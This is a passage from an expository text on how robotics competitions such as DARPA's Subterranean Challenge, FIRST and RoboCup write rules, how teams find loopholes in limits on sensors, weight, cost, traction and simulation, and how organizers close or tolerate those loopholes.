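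One team thought DARPA was too strict. It wanted to run without any supervisor, and argued in 2020 that the crew should at least see the map, since a real rescue party would have it. It suggested showing the map with a delay of 10 or 15 minutes. DARPA refused because, in some of the situations it had in mind, the supervisor would be far from the people launching robots. The team had a point about realism, but a 15-minute-old map is still useful in an hour-long search, and a crew that could read it could have told the supervisor where to send the next robot.

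### Walls that exist only in software

The virtual competition had no supervisor or crew to watch. The new difficulty was that simulated robots are separated only if somebody programs the separation. Two robots' cameras are streams of numbers in the same system, without the 50 metres of rock that would stop one robot from reading the other's camera in a mine.

Before the first scored event, a competitor asked DARPA about a loophole that seemed to go against the spirit of the challenge. The program controlling any one robot could also read every other robot's sensors and command those robots. DARPA had answered the question by March 2019.

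Suppose a robot finds a backpack 600 metres beyond radio range and travels at one metre a second. It needs ten minutes to get back into range and report the backpack, unless the team has placed other robots along the way to relay the message. If a program at the entrance could have read the robot's camera directly, it could have reported the backpack at once. The team would then have avoided the communication problem, which DARPA considered central to the challenge.

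DARPA replied that it would isolate the controllers in scored runs. SubT's software sent data in named streams called topics. A controller could use only topics that began with its own robot's name, and could not use the simulator's world topics, which describe the whole simulated environment.

Access to the simulator's world data would have helped teams even more. A simulator has to store the exact position of everything in it to work out what each sensor detects. A robot that could read its own true position would not have built up errors in estimating where it was, so the requirement to locate objects within five metres would no longer have tested its navigation. DARPA gave virtual robots their true position only in the staging area, to help them align with its coordinates, and they had to track it themselves after that.

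With the direct routes closed, robots had to send every message to each other through DARPA's radio model, a part of the simulator that decided whether the message would arrive. Reports of objects also had to start at a robot and reach the virtual base station through this model. At first, the model relied mainly on distance, along with limits on the size and rate of messages, so a wall of rock had no more effect than open air. DARPA planned to add the effects of obstacles. Until it did, a team might have scored well by sending messages between robots on opposite sides of a wall without breaking any rules.

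One reason for a competitor to reveal a loophole instead of keeping it for the event was that teams had to know what would be available before they designed anything. Another competitor, asking for a list of permitted topics, said the answer would have a large impact on possible solutions. A team that secretly built its software around open access would have lost months of work if DARPA removed that access. This was a serious risk when several teams were studying the same simulator.

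Isolation blocked the routes that DARPA knew about. To cover others, the 2021 rules included an intent clause requiring entries to make full use of the simulator's mechanics and "not seek to circumvent" them. DARPA's examples of these mechanics were the radio model, the batteries and the damage to vehicles. Officials could check for violations by replaying a run from its logs.

Under the same rules, a simulated robot with a flat battery could no longer move but, unlike a real one, could still process data and pass on messages. A team could therefore have sent robots along a passage until their batteries ran out and kept them as radio relays for the rest of the run. The rules expressly permitted this, so it would not have been circumvention, but it would have avoided part of the problem of limited endurance.

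Damage was also difficult to simulate. For the cave round in 2020, DARPA added falling rocks but did not expect to model the damage they did to robots. A rock could knock a robot over or block its path, but a robot that stayed upright could drive on unharmed. The 2012 draft rules for the virtual Robotics Challenge had measured damage by counting shocks to the robot's centre of mass. A run would have scored zero after three shocks above a set limit, so an operator could have taken two hard falls and lost only time. Under the same draft, if a team had to restart its software, the clock would keep running and the robot would stay where it was, so nobody could use a software crash to get out of a ditch.

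### Movements that only work in the simulator

All these rules assume that the simulator moves robots realistically. RoboCup's 3D simulation league shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Its teams of simulated humanoids play soccer in a simulator called SimSpark (RoboCup, 2021), and many of them learn to walk and kick by trial and error. A program varies a movement, runs it in the simulator, and keeps the changes that make the robot walk faster or kick farther. Nothing in this process favors movements that a real robot could perform.

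Some of the learned movements have exploited the physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates forces and contacts. One weak point is contact between parts of the same robot. A humanoid with 20 moving parts has 190 pairs of parts that might touch, so 22 players have 4,180, not counting contact between players. An engine runs faster if it ignores most of these pairs. But if it ignores contact between a robot's legs, they can pass through each other, and training may produce a stride that no physical robot could take.

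A learning program may find a stride in which parts of the simulated robot overlap, without its developers intending it or noticing until they watch the robot in slow motion. The league responded by treating a robot's collisions with itself as a foul, which discourages such strides without requiring a perfect physics engine. Teams then have a reason to include the penalty in training, so that the program avoids these strides from the start. If the referee software tolerates a small overlap, though, the program will tend to learn strides that use the full allowance.

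An organizer can catch some of these tricks by changing the simulator's physics between runs. The 2012 plans for the virtual Robotics Challenge included varying the friction between the robot, the ground and other objects. DARPA wanted to represent gravel, ice and spills, but the variation would also expose a walk that worked only at one exact value of friction. It would not expose legs that pass through each other, because that trick doesn't depend on friction.

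## Limiting robot designs and inspecting them

Teams can make a task easier through their choice of hardware. A soccer robot with a camera that sees in every direction doesn't have to look for the ball, and a robot with feet that hook into the carpet can win a shoving match even with a mediocre driver. Organizers usually respond by limiting size, weight, parts or cost. These limits are proxies too. Organizers who limit weight mostly want evenly matched robots, but a team can often stay under the limit and still get the advantage it was meant to prevent.

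### Gripping the carpet

In FIRST's 2002 game, three movable goals stood in the middle of the field. Each weighed about 130 pounds, according to FIRSTwiki's *Zone Zeal*, and two pairs of robots had two minutes to fill them with balls and drag them into their own scoring zones. The robots could weigh up to 130 pounds themselves. On a level floor,

greatest possible push = grip × weight

where grip is the coefficient of friction between the robot and the floor. A weight limit therefore evens out the pushing only if all the robots grip equally well. With a grip of 1, two opposing robots at the limit could push with 260 pounds of force between them. A robot of the same weight that hooked into the carpet and achieved a grip of 2.5 could push with 325 pounds, if its motors were strong enough, and move both of them.

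FIRST's *Appendix A* (2002) banned gaining traction with adhesives or by damaging the field. It singled out Velcro because Velcro might harm the carpet, but it did not mention metal. A team could have fitted metal bristles or studs and argued that they left the carpet intact, and an inspector would have had to run the robot on a piece of carpet to check. The checklist in FIRST's *Team Update #7* (2002) covered only carpet damage from wheels, so read literally it did not apply to a robot that gripped with feet.

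The next year's rule, in FIRST's *The Robot* (2003), named studs and cleats. FIRST gave no reason alongside the rule, so it is unclear how many robots had used them or how many matches those robots had won. The wording got longer in later versions, as the checklist in FIRST (2005) and the current manual show.

| Year | Banned means of traction | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Adhesives, Velcro, anything that damages the field | None named in the rule; wheels in the checklist |
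| 2003 | The same, plus metal or hard plastic studs, cleats and other attachments | Wheels, tracks and other parts intended to provide traction |
| 2005 | Metal, sandpaper, tape, cleats or similar | Traction devices and anchors |
| 2026 | Surface features that could damage the field, with metal, sandpaper and cleats among the examples | Every part designed to drive or brake the robot against the carpet |

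In 2002 FIRST relied mostly on banning damage, which shows up only after a robot has driven. Since 2003 it has also banned features that an inspector can see before the first match. The drawback is that a metal foot that would have done no harm is now illegal. Defining traction devices by what they do matters as much as listing materials, because it stopped teams from arguing that a foot is not a wheel, or that an anchor doesn't move the robot.

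### One weight limit, several robots

The 2002 rules also let teams swap mechanisms between matches, as long as inspectors had seen them all, and inspectors weighed only the heaviest configuration. Suppose a team had a 90-pound base and three 40-pound attachments, one for gathering balls, one for dragging goals and one for getting in the way. Its robot would weigh 130 pounds in every match, but the team would have brought 210 pounds of machinery and could choose the best attachment for each opponent, while a rival with a single configuration would have to compromise.

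FIRST evidently expected this, since the checklist from FIRST (2003) had spaces for the weights of three alternatives. A year later, FIRST (2004) required all possible configurations *combined* to weigh 130 pounds or less. The team in the example would have had to fit all three attachments into 40 pounds.

The current rules are less strict. FIRST allows 115 pounds in a match and 150 pounds for everything the team presents at inspection, not counting the battery and bumpers. A team with an 80-pound base can bring two 35-pound attachments and use one at a time.

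That created a new way around the limit. Teams must have a robot inspected again after changing it, so a team could leave the second attachment out of the first inspection and present it later. In one of FIRST's examples, a robot and its two mechanisms weigh 175 pounds together. The team passes inspection with mechanism A, plays a match, switches to B, passes again, and then goes back to A. Each inspection is legal on its own. A rule headed "Don't exploit re-inspection" now forbids the sequence, and a team that breaks it must settle on one configuration for the rest of the event.

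But FIRST allows a team to go back to A if B breaks. The scales would show the same readings in the same order in both cases, so the lead inspector has to find out what the team intended. In FIRST's example, the inspector asks and the team admits what it intended.

### Six hundred dollars

A small, light part can still do most of a robot's work if a team can afford it. FIRST limits most individual items to a fair market value of $600, and its manual covers several ways a team might try to get around this. In one example, a supplier sells a robotic arm for $630, or its hand, wrist and arm separately for $210 each. A team may not buy the three pieces and reassemble them, because they work only as that one arm. But four $500 wheel modules would be legal, even though the set costs $2,000. Each module counts separately because teams can use them in other numbers and arrangements.

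Teams must count a part at the price suppliers charge, even if they bought it for less. A part bought for $300 at a garage sale counts as $700 if that is what suppliers charge. FIRST also requires suppliers to sell to every team and bars any supplier that a team wholly owns, so that a team can't set up a company to sell itself a special gearbox cheaply.

FIRST deliberately leaves a gap in its cost rules. If a machine shop donates two hours of work on $400 worth of titanium, the team has to count the labor at the shop's normal rate. At $120 an hour, the part would cost $640 and be illegal. But if the shop is a sponsor and its machinists are members of the team, the labor counts as free and the part costs $400. FIRST encourages this arrangement because it wants more companies to work with students. A research sponsor trying to compare designs at equal cost would consider the exemption a loophole.

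The limit does little to equalize budgets, because the 2026 budget rules cap only the cost of individual items. A rich team can buy as many $590 parts as its robot can carry. In 2003, FIRST also capped the total cost of additional components at $3,500.

### Holding the ball

In the RoboCup Small Size League, wheeled robots play soccer with a golf ball. Many hold it with a dribbler, a device that spins the ball to keep it against the robot. A robot that could enclose the ball completely would never lose it, and its team could win without much passing or positioning.

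The league allows dribblers but requires 80 percent of the ball, seen from above, to stay outside the robot's convex hull, which is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the robot. If the robot has a straight front, a ball 43 millimetres across can extend about 11 millimetres inside that outline.

Without the rubber band, a team could trap the ball between two prongs while keeping it outside the robot's body. FIRST measures a robot's perimeter the same way, with a taut string that runs straight across any gap in the frame.

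A very sticky roller could hold the ball firmly while leaving 80 percent of it exposed, so the league also requires that another robot be able to take the ball away. This second requirement is closer to what the league wants, but it is harder to check because the result depends on how strong the other robot is. An inspector can check the 80 percent requirement with a photograph.

### Likeness to people

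Each of those rules forbids a particular advantage, while RoboCup's Humanoid League requires robots to resemble people. It does so because RoboCup's long-term goal is to field humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of the century.

The league did not start with a full definition. *RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives* (Baltes, Sadeghnejad et al., 2014) describes small robots from the Osaka company VStone that moved quickly and steadily and had a 360-degree camera system in the head. They won the soccer competition twice in a row. Their walking must have helped, but the camera was also an advantage, because a player that sees the whole field never has to decide where to look or remember where the ball was when it turned away.

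That would be good engineering in a contest for the best soccer robot. But over several years of discussion, most participants in the Humanoid League came to think that robots should have human-like sensors and human-like kinematics (the way their limbs and joints are arranged and move). The league banned all-round vision and active sensors, such as laser scanners and ultrasound, which send out a signal and measure what comes back.

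Body proportions matter for a similar reason. A standing robot tips over when its centre of mass moves past the edge of its feet. If its centre of mass is 30 centimetres above the middle of 12-centimetre feet, the robot can lean forward about 11 degrees before it falls. With feet twice as long, it can lean about 22 degrees. A league that didn't limit foot size would therefore be testing balance much less than it appeared to.

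A rule that robots must resemble a given model covers devices the rules committee hasn't thought of, which a list of banned parts cannot do. But the organizer needs a model for the robots to resemble, and DARPA could hardly have named one for a robot that searches caves.

### Putting a price on robots

In SubT's virtual competition, each team had 1,000 "SubT Credits" to spend on simulated robots from a shared catalogue. DARPA set each robot's price based on factors such as its real cost, packed size and sensors. DARPA would not score an entry that went over budget.

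Teams with physical robots had no such budget, and DARPA did not limit the size or number of their machines. Building costs and metre-wide passages already limited them to some extent. In a simulator, a team can copy its best robot indefinitely for free, so DARPA had to set a limit itself.

It also allowed no more than five robots of one type. This cap affected only the cheaper robots, since six at 167 credits or more would exceed the budget. Changing a robot's sensors did not make it a new type, so a team could not get around the cap by ordering five with one camera and five with another.

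An organizer who sets prices for robots doesn't have to decide whether a design is legitimate. But if one robot is far too good for its price, every team will buy it, and the sponsor will learn little about the others. DARPA reserved the right to change prices during the competition to encourage teams to explore other designs. Raising the price of a popular robot makes it less attractive without banning it, though the increase may affect a team that has built its software around five of them much as a ban would.

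Teams could also propose new robots for the catalogue. DARPA would check each model and make the ones it accepted available to every team. This kept any team from winning with a private robot that worked only in theory, but it also left teams with little reason to design new robots.

The Humanoid League had tried something similar in its first years, according to Baltes and colleagues. A goal by a remote-controlled robot counted half as much as one by an autonomous robot, and the league applied a smaller discount to teams with commercial robots. Some entrants in 2002 could not act without remote control, so a ban would have excluded them. By 2004 every robot was autonomous, and the league dropped the discounts.

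### Checking before the event

Organizers can enforce a design limit only if they know what teams have built. For its first desert race, DARPA reviewed a technical paper on every vehicle. A team could have described a pickup truck and then brought a bulldozer, so DARPA required teams to report any change of approach at least 14 days before the final inspection. It expected teams to improve their code, sensors or suspension, but it would disqualify a vehicle that differed substantially from the approved description.

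DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2021) required SubT teams to send videos showing each type of physical robot travelling at least 25 metres by itself, with two right-angle turns and a narrow passage. At least one robot also had to identify nine kinds of object in the dark. Five months before the final, teams had to list every type of robot they expected to bring, and they needed approval for significant changes.

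A video shows that a robot can do something, but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten takes, and the team will send the successful take. For the emergency stop, DARPA wanted the robot and the controls in the same shot. For the 25-metre drive, it only encouraged teams to show the operator's screen, so a team could have steered the robot from behind the camera. But DARPA could ask for more videos or visit the team, and a robot that needed steering would probably have scored badly in the final.

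Virtual teams qualified by finding one of 20 objects in a practice scenario that DARPA released in advance, and they could try as often as they liked. A team could have looked up one object's location and sent a robot straight to it. This was fairly harmless because DARPA scored the real event on scenarios that teams had not seen.

The Humanoid League's qualifying video lost much of its value for another reason: teams could buy a robot that already had the skills it tested. Baltes and colleagues write that the video had to show a robot approaching a ball, kicking it into the goal and getting up after falling. In 2011 the Korean company Robotis introduced DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid that could already walk, kick and get up when it was delivered. Half the teams that applied for the smallest size class in 2014 used it or had based their robot on it. Some teams that had built their own robots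 thought this was unfair, while others thought only performance should count. The league allowed bought robots but required teams using them to explain what they had improved.

FIRST inspects robots in person at each event, with several people sharing the work. In slides for its inspectors, FIRST (2005) tells them that they "will not see everything" and should look for major problems, especially dangerous ones. The team remains responsible for following the rules.

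Even a thorough inspector would be unable to see some violations. FIRST allows a robot to reach 12 inches beyond its frame and lets teams enforce this limit in software. It also lets them revise their code without another inspection, unless the change significantly affects the robot's size or legality. A team could show an inspector an arm that stops at 12 inches, then load a program that lets it reach 20. The robot would look the same, so a referee would have to notice the violation during a match. A metal stop on the arm would be much easier to check than a software limit.

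A mechanism's age is even harder to see. FIRST requires teams to build their robot's major mechanisms after it announces the game in January. It warns them not to build an arm in December, leave off a small part, and attach that part later. But it doesn't say how much of the work must be new, and instead asks for the team's "honest assessment".

### Do the limits stop innovation?

A sponsor that wants new ideas risks excluding them when it restricts what people may build. The Humanoid League banned a camera that had just helped a team win, as well as laser scanners, which many robots in SubT relied on. Baltes and colleagues argue that the ban on active sensors was not a major restriction, because most teams already used ordinary cameras. That was true at the time, but a ban does most of its harm later, when the sensor has become cheap and good and nobody in the league has tried it.

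DARPA handled this better in 2003. Its chief judge could change a rule to admit a promising design, and it invited entrants to point out any rule that stood in their way. This works only for teams willing to reveal their ideas early, and DARPA still decides whether to change the rule.

FIRST can reject part of the objection. It listed safety and "an intentional design challenge" among the reasons for its constraints. Students learn by building a useful machine within a weight limit, and FIRST does not need the machine afterwards. The current manual adds that a fixed list of motors gives all teams access to the same motors and lets inspectors check them quickly.

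Looser limits can also drive teams away. In 2013 RoboCup's trustees complained that its leagues were making only small improvements, and the Humanoid League responded by raising the maximum height in its smallest class from 60 to 90 centimetres. Larger robots need stronger and more expensive motors, and the biggest have to be shipped as cargo. Baltes and colleagues name three long-standing teams that stayed away in 2014 for financial reasons, although rising registration fees may have contributed.

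The RoboCup Small Size League has split into two divisions. Advanced teams play with up to 11 robots on a large field, and newer teams play with up to six on a smaller one. This lets the league make the top division harder without forcing new teams to build five more robots.

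## Trying the rules out and changing them

People who write rules know what they meant, so they have trouble noticing what else the words allow. Organizers therefore publish drafts, answer questions and hold events that don't count. They also keep correcting the rules during and after the season. Early corrections cause little rework because teams have built very little, while a late one can make a finished robot illegal.

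### Drafts and public questions

For SubT, DARPA planned to publish draft rules at least nine months before the first scored event, which was in August 2019, and final rules at least three months before each event. That left about six months for comments.

Competitors posted comments on an online forum, and DARPA's replies were provisional until it issued them in an official list of questions and answers. The list reached its thirteenth revision in November 2021, with 245 numbered questions. DARPA had answered 64 of them by the end of October 2018, more than nine months before the first scored event, and 150 by the eve of that event.

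In some of their questions, competitors pointed out mistakes. One noticed that a table of reference points had its y-axis reversed, which could have led a team to report objects on the wrong side of the course. Another found that the cell phone model DARPA had specified did not seem to exist. DARPA also improved rules that contained no mistake. When a competitor asked why the coordinate axes did not follow the convention of ROS, the robot software behind the virtual competition, DARPA changed them.

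DARPA did not always keep to its schedule. It had promised two documents three months before its April 2019 rehearsal: a specification of the objects and a protocol for reporting them. Both were late. One competitor listed nine questions the team needed to settle, including how many objects there would be and which point on an object counted as its position.

The questions also helped change the rule on prior knowledge. In 2019 DARPA told a team that it could not use data from its first run to train its software for a later run at the same event. Teams then asked whether they could make a smaller change, raising the confidence a robot needed before reporting an object if it had reported too many false positives on its first run.

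DARPA admitted in January 2020 that its ban on using knowledge from earlier runs was difficult to enforce exactly, and it offered two tests. It was more likely to allow a change if the change would help on "any generic third course", and if the supervisor or pit crew could have made it during the run. Raising the threshold passed both tests. Retraining the software remained illegal. Pictures from one mine might well help a robot in another, so the second test explains that decision better than the first. By the 2021 final, DARPA no longer expressly prohibited knowledge from earlier runs.

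### Why a team would report a loophole

A competitor who found that simulated robots could read each other's sensors publicly reported this to DARPA. As described earlier, a team that built its software around such a loophole risked losing months of work, and it also had to consider what loopholes its rivals might find.

Eleven teams came to the first scored event for physical robots, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Robotics Teams Are Getting Ready for DARPA's SubT Challenge*. Suppose one of them had found a loophole, and each of the other ten had a one-in-five chance of finding it independently. The chance that at least one of the ten would find it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so keeping quiet would rarely give the first team an advantage over all the others. If that team thought a richer rival could exploit the loophole better, it would be better off asking DARPA to close it.

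Other teams asked because they hoped for permission. One competitor asked whether a group could enter the virtual competition as two teams, "Solution1" and "Solution2". If each entry had an independent 20 percent chance of winning, entering twice would have raised the group's chance to 36 percent. DARPA replied that each team could submit one final entry and that separate teams had to differ in personnel, approach and code. The group lost nothing by asking. If it had entered twice without asking, DARPA might have discovered the overlap later and thrown out both entries.

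Public questions reveal the loophole to every rival. That does little harm if the organizer can close it, as DARPA did by isolating the simulated robots. It is riskier when the organizer can only make the loophole less useful, as with maps from earlier runs. DARPA's list is also not enough to judge how well the method worked overall, because it leaves out any loopholes that teams found and kept to themselves.

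### Rehearsals

Organizers may need a rehearsal to learn what happens when a tired team has to follow a rule in a dark mine. DARPA's rehearsal was the practice event mentioned earlier, the SubT Integration Exercise (STIX), held in a Colorado mine. DARPA's *With Insights from Integration Exercise, SubT Challenge Competitors Prepare for Tunnel Circuit* (2019) describes how nine teams, in three groups, each had a day to experiment and then a day to attempt a one-hour mock scored run. DARPA added smoke with a theatrical smoke machine.

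IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reported that DARPA would also use the exercise to check its own testing arrangements. For example, DARPA attached tracking transponders to the robots before settling the transponders' final design. It also said it might add sound or movement to the manikins that stood in for survivors, depending on the tests and teams' feedback. One team noticed afterwards that a manikin had been lying down at STIX, while the specification for the first scored event described survivors as sitting. DARPA confirmed that they would be sitting.

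Because nothing was at stake, DARPA could relax its rules. A team that had not finished its radio-laying robot asked whether staff could place the radios by hand, and DARPA said it would probably agree for part of the course. The team could then test the rest of its system instead of losing the whole run because it lacked one robot.

STIX was closed to the public, and DARPA did not plan to release the results, so it was safer for a team to fail there. But a team with a deliberate exploit still had good reason to save it for a scored event. Rehearsals are therefore better at exposing accidents and unclear instructions than deliberate exploits.

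FIRST holds its rehearsal, Week Zero, much closer to the season. The 2025 event had 31 teams and came before 25 official events in the first week of competition, according to FIRST's *Notes Heading Into Week 1* (2025). Frank Merrick of FIRST wrote in *We Got Game! And More!* (2018) that the designers are always a little anxious at Week Zero because they never know how a game will play until real teams try it. The 2018 event took place on a Saturday, when some robots were still incomplete, and teams had to stop building the following Tuesday night. If Week Zero had exposed a serious flaw in the game, FIRST could hardly have asked thousands of teams to redesign their robots in three days.

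Trying the rules out can reveal problems that drawings would not show. In 2026, the weight of a full load of balls could bend a robot's surfaces outwards, past the size limits. An inspector who measured the robot empty would have passed it. FIRST's *Week 0 & Reminders for Week 1* told teams to check their robots with a full load.

### Touching the anchor

In the 2025 game, robots earned points at the end of a match by hanging from a suspended cage. They were not allowed to touch a part of the field called the anchor, which could have made the climb easier. FIRST excused contact only if it was both momentary and inconsequential. Otherwise, the opponents received the points for a major foul and the robot lost its climb points.

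At Week Zero, robots touched the anchor for longer than a moment without gaining anything from it. A robot might get stuck against it while driving past. Under the rule as written, a referee would have had to penalize that robot as heavily as one that pushed off the anchor to lift itself.

FIRST's *Team Update 13* (2025) removed the word "momentary" on 18 February, so that only the effect of the contact mattered. It also stated that the rule was meant to stop robots from using the anchor to make climbing easier. Its examples classed bumping into the anchor during a climb as inconsequential, but not pushing against it to leave the floor or using it to steady the robot or stop the cage from swinging.

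The new wording is fairer but harder for referees to apply. FIRST added that some contact that absorbs a robot's energy might still be inconsequential, but when a robot swings into the anchor and comes to rest, the contact both absorbs its energy and steadies it. A referee with a stopwatch could have applied the old rule consistently, though the results would often have been unfair.

The correction came late, but it caused teams very little trouble because it relaxed the rule. Robots that never touched the anchor were still legal. If FIRST had instead discovered that a popular climbing arm depended on a loophole, it would have had to either leave the loophole open or make many finished arms useless.

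### Freezing the rules

At some point teams need the rules to stop changing, even if the rules still have faults. After the first virtual SubT event, a competitor asked DARPA to guarantee at least two weeks without changes to the simulator before final submissions. DARPA replied that one of the key lessons it had learned was the value of stability, and that it would introduce freeze dates. For the next event, it stopped accepting new sensor arrangements on 11 December 2019 and froze the software a week later.

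A freeze also preserves known problems. The next event's objects included heated ceiling vents, but the simulated robots had no thermal cameras. One team complained that the ordinary cameras could hardly see the ceiling. DARPA was planning to add more types of sensor but did not expect to finish them before the freeze. The team planned to look for the vents with ordinary cameras anyway.

The same event raised a harder question about fairness. To qualify, a virtual team had to find five objects in a practice scenario by 3 January 2020. One competitor pointed out that the best score on the qualification leaderboard was still zero, and that a communication fault in the simulator had been fixed only on 17 December. The competitor asked for more time or for a threshold of one or two objects, but DARPA refused both.

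Teams that had planned around the published threshold could reasonably expect DARPA to keep it. But if nobody met it, DARPA would have had no event, and the fault was in DARPA's simulator, not the teams' robots. DARPA could also avoid an empty field by waiving qualification for teams that had done well enough at the earlier event. For the 2021 final, it asked virtual teams to find only one object.

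### Announcing that a rule may change

FIRST calls its official in-season changes *team updates*. According to its *Event Experience*, these cover every change to the season's official documents except typo corrections. In the FIRST Tech Challenge, its league for smaller robots, FIRST published a team update every Thursday for ten weeks, starting on 17 September 2026.

Some changes cause little resentment because FIRST has announced in advance that they may happen. In the 2026–27 game, alliances earn extra ranking points when they reach certain scores. FIRST sets those thresholds at the start of the season and may raise them for later championships, depending on how quickly robots improve. FIRST's *Team Update 10* (2026) kept the thresholds the same for regional championships but left open an increase for the world championship.

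For its 2020 game, FIRST had promised not to change similar thresholds between weeks of ordinary competition, according to its *MATCH Play*. It could raise them only for championships. Without that promise, a ranking point might have been harder to earn in March than in February.

### The hoarding rule

On 12 November 2026, FIRST changed the Tech Challenge rule against hoarding scoring elements, the objects that robots collect for points. An alliance that gathers enough of them into a corner can stop its opponents from scoring without scoring much itself. FIRST printed the old and new wording together, and the likeliest reading is this:

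| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| What an alliance may not do | *Strategically* keep its opponents from more than eight scoring elements | Keep its opponents from more than eight scoring elements |
| If the hoarding is not strategic | No violation | Verbal warning |
| If the hoarding is strategic | Major foul and yellow card | Major foul and yellow card |

The reverse order would make little sense, because a rule that banned only strategic hoarding would leave nothing for a verbal warning to cover.

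An alliance used to break the rule only if its action was strategic, but now whether the action was strategic affects how severe the penalty is. Suppose a driver clears a path through the field and leaves ten scoring elements trapped behind the robot. Under the old rule, a referee who was unsure of the driver's purpose had to either give a major foul and a yellow card or do nothing. The referee can now give a warning.

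A warning may also make the referee's next decision easier. FIRST defines strategic actions as those aimed at a competitive advantage. The definition includes reckless actions with foreseeable consequences but excludes accidents. Once a referee has told a driver that the robot is trapping scoring elements, the driver will have trouble claiming a minute later that the same result was unforeseeable.

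The drawback is that an alliance may get away with hoarding once if it can make it look accidental. FIRST tried to limit this by explaining that an alliance is probably acting strategically if it herds more than eight of the relevant elements into a small area or positions a robot to block access to them. The threshold leaves a smaller loophole, because an alliance can deliberately keep exactly eight elements from its opponents without breaking this rule.

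FIRST had made "strategic" a defined term only that season. Readers are supposed to take the manual for its larger robots literally, but the 2026–27 Tech Challenge manual relies on volunteers to make "good-faith judgement calls" instead of trying to cover every situation. The updates then restored some of the detail. On 15 October, FIRST warned that a robot that repeatedly controlled more than the limit of four scoring elements would probably look strategic, even if it had a mechanism to keep four and discard the rest. Teams with such a mechanism probably learned how referees were likely to treat it only after they had built it.

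### Changing the rules between seasons

Organizers can deal with less urgent problems after the season. FIRST did this with the A-Stop, a button that halts a robot during the opening part of a match, when it runs without a driver. In 2024, some teams pressed it at the very start to keep the robot from running its program at all, but if they pressed it too early, the match could not begin. This unplanned use gave nobody an unfair advantage, so for 2025 FIRST let teams press the button before the match.

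RoboCup's leagues play much the same game every year, so a flaw can last longer, but their committees also have longer to study it. In the Small Size League, the Technical and Organizing Committee maintains the rulebook and keeps its source on GitHub, a website for tracking changes to software and text. The league numbers individual changes in its summaries, so teams can see what the committee altered and when.

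The league later revised some of its own rule changes. In 2013 it introduced a penalty kick for having more than one defender in the defense area while the ball was there. A year later, it narrowed the rule to cases where the extra defender touched the ball. In 2021 it let teams substitute robots while the ball was in play, and in 2024 it added a punishment for excessive substitution. The summary gives no reason for the punishment, but teams had probably begun to use substitution for more than replacing broken robots.

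The league also phases in changes that cost money. It offered a larger field as an option in 2014 and made it compulsory in 2015. RoboCup's Middle Size League, whose wheeled robots play on a bigger field, phases in changes over several years, and its *Middle Size Robot League Roadmap for Rules and Regulations* (2025) sets out changes up to 2030. The committee wants each year's changes to be a reasonable amount of work for every team, and wants teams to be able to fit new hardware into their normal upgrades.

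One planned change would stop teams from fitting their vision software to a single yellow ball. In 2025 the league would provide other balls for testing only. In 2026 the organizers would choose one of five balls 10 to 20 minutes before each match. Teams would have photographs of all five before the tournament, and each team could veto one. From 2028, teams would first see the balls at the tournament, and the referee would pick one just before kickoff, so their software would need to recognize unfamiliar balls.

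The roadmap also addresses a loophole before anyone can use it. The league wants to admit commercial robots and other new designs, but existing robots can recognize opponents by the black lower part they all have. A robot that looked different might be almost invisible to its opponents' software. RoboCup therefore planned to require any team with such a robot to publish working detection software at least two months before the tournament, and to forbid changes to the robot's appearance after that. In 2026 it would limit the new designs mainly to goalkeepers, test matches and games where the opponent agreed. The committee would have a year to look for abuses before opening every position to them in 2027.

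Announcing rule changes years ahead has limits. Several entries for 2028 to 2030 are still question marks, and each year's committee may depart slightly from the plan, so a team that buys equipment in 2026 for a change planned for 2029 takes a small risk. A roadmap also doesn't help with a loophole that somebody discovers on the first morning of a tournament.

### Patching now or waiting

An organizer who finds a loophole during a season has to compare the harm it will do in the remaining matches with the harm of changing the rule. The loophole's harm depends on how many teams can copy the tactic, how often it decides a match, and whether it can injure anyone. The harm of changing the rule depends largely on what teams have already built.

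Changes to scoring are often the easiest to justify. When FIRST corrected its ranking formula in 2010, no team had to replace a part. Hardware changes need a stronger reason. On 5 November 2026, FIRST updated the Tech Challenge rules to require that sliding contacts and slip rings in critical power paths be unmodified commercial parts. A team that had made its own would have had to buy a replacement, but a badly made power connection can overheat, and delaying the change until the next season would have left that risk in place.

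Organizers can lose teams' trust either by banning a loophole or by leaving it open. If they ban legal designs whenever rivals complain, teams have less reason to try unusual ideas, and those that do will hide them until the last moment, so organizers would hear about fewer loopholes during the question period. But if they leave an obvious exploit alone, they put the teams that noticed it and decided not to use it at a disadvantage.

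Organizers have options between banning a tactic and doing nothing. They can reduce the points it earns, give warnings for a while before imposing penalties, or announce that it will be illegal next year. Reducing the points may work well when a team has spent money on exploiting a loophole, because the team keeps a working robot and loses only part of its advantage.

### The container race of 2015

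FIRST's 2015 game, Recycle Rush, is a hard case. Robots stacked plastic boxes called totes and put recycling containers on top. A low step that robots could not cross divided the field, so each alliance worked on its own half and could do little to obstruct the other (FIRST, 2015). But some containers stood on the step, where both alliances could reach them.

PRHS Robotics' *2015 Recycle Rush* lists 2 points for a tote, 4 points per level for a container on a stack, and 6 for a piece of litter (a pool noodle) in the container. A stack of six totes was therefore worth 12 points by itself. With a container and litter on top, it was worth

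12 + (4 × 6) + 6 = 42 points

An alliance that took a container from the step also kept it from its opponents. If both alliances had a six-tote stack without a container, the one that took the last container gained 30 points and denied the other 30, a difference of 60.

Matches began with 15 seconds in which the robots ran without drivers, so teams could program an arm to shoot out at the starting signal. When two strong alliances met, the race for the containers could end within the first second and decide the match. Gunn Robotics, a high-school team, called its container grabber "arguably more important than our tote stacker".

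Whether this was a loophole is debatable. FIRST had put the containers where both sides could reach them, and building a very fast arm takes engineering skill. But the game was about stacking, and it tested stacking poorly if the better stackers could lose in the first second.

FIRST seems to have kept the containers' value and position the same for the season. The obvious fixes all had problems. If FIRST had kept robots away from the step until the drivers took over, the race would have started 15 seconds later. Reserving half the containers for each alliance would have ended the race, but it would also have made the fastest arms nearly useless after teams had spent weeks building them. Halving the points per level would have made the race matter less by reducing the value of a container and its litter on a six-tote stack from 30 points to 18, but it would also have reduced the value of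 every ordinary stack with a container on it.

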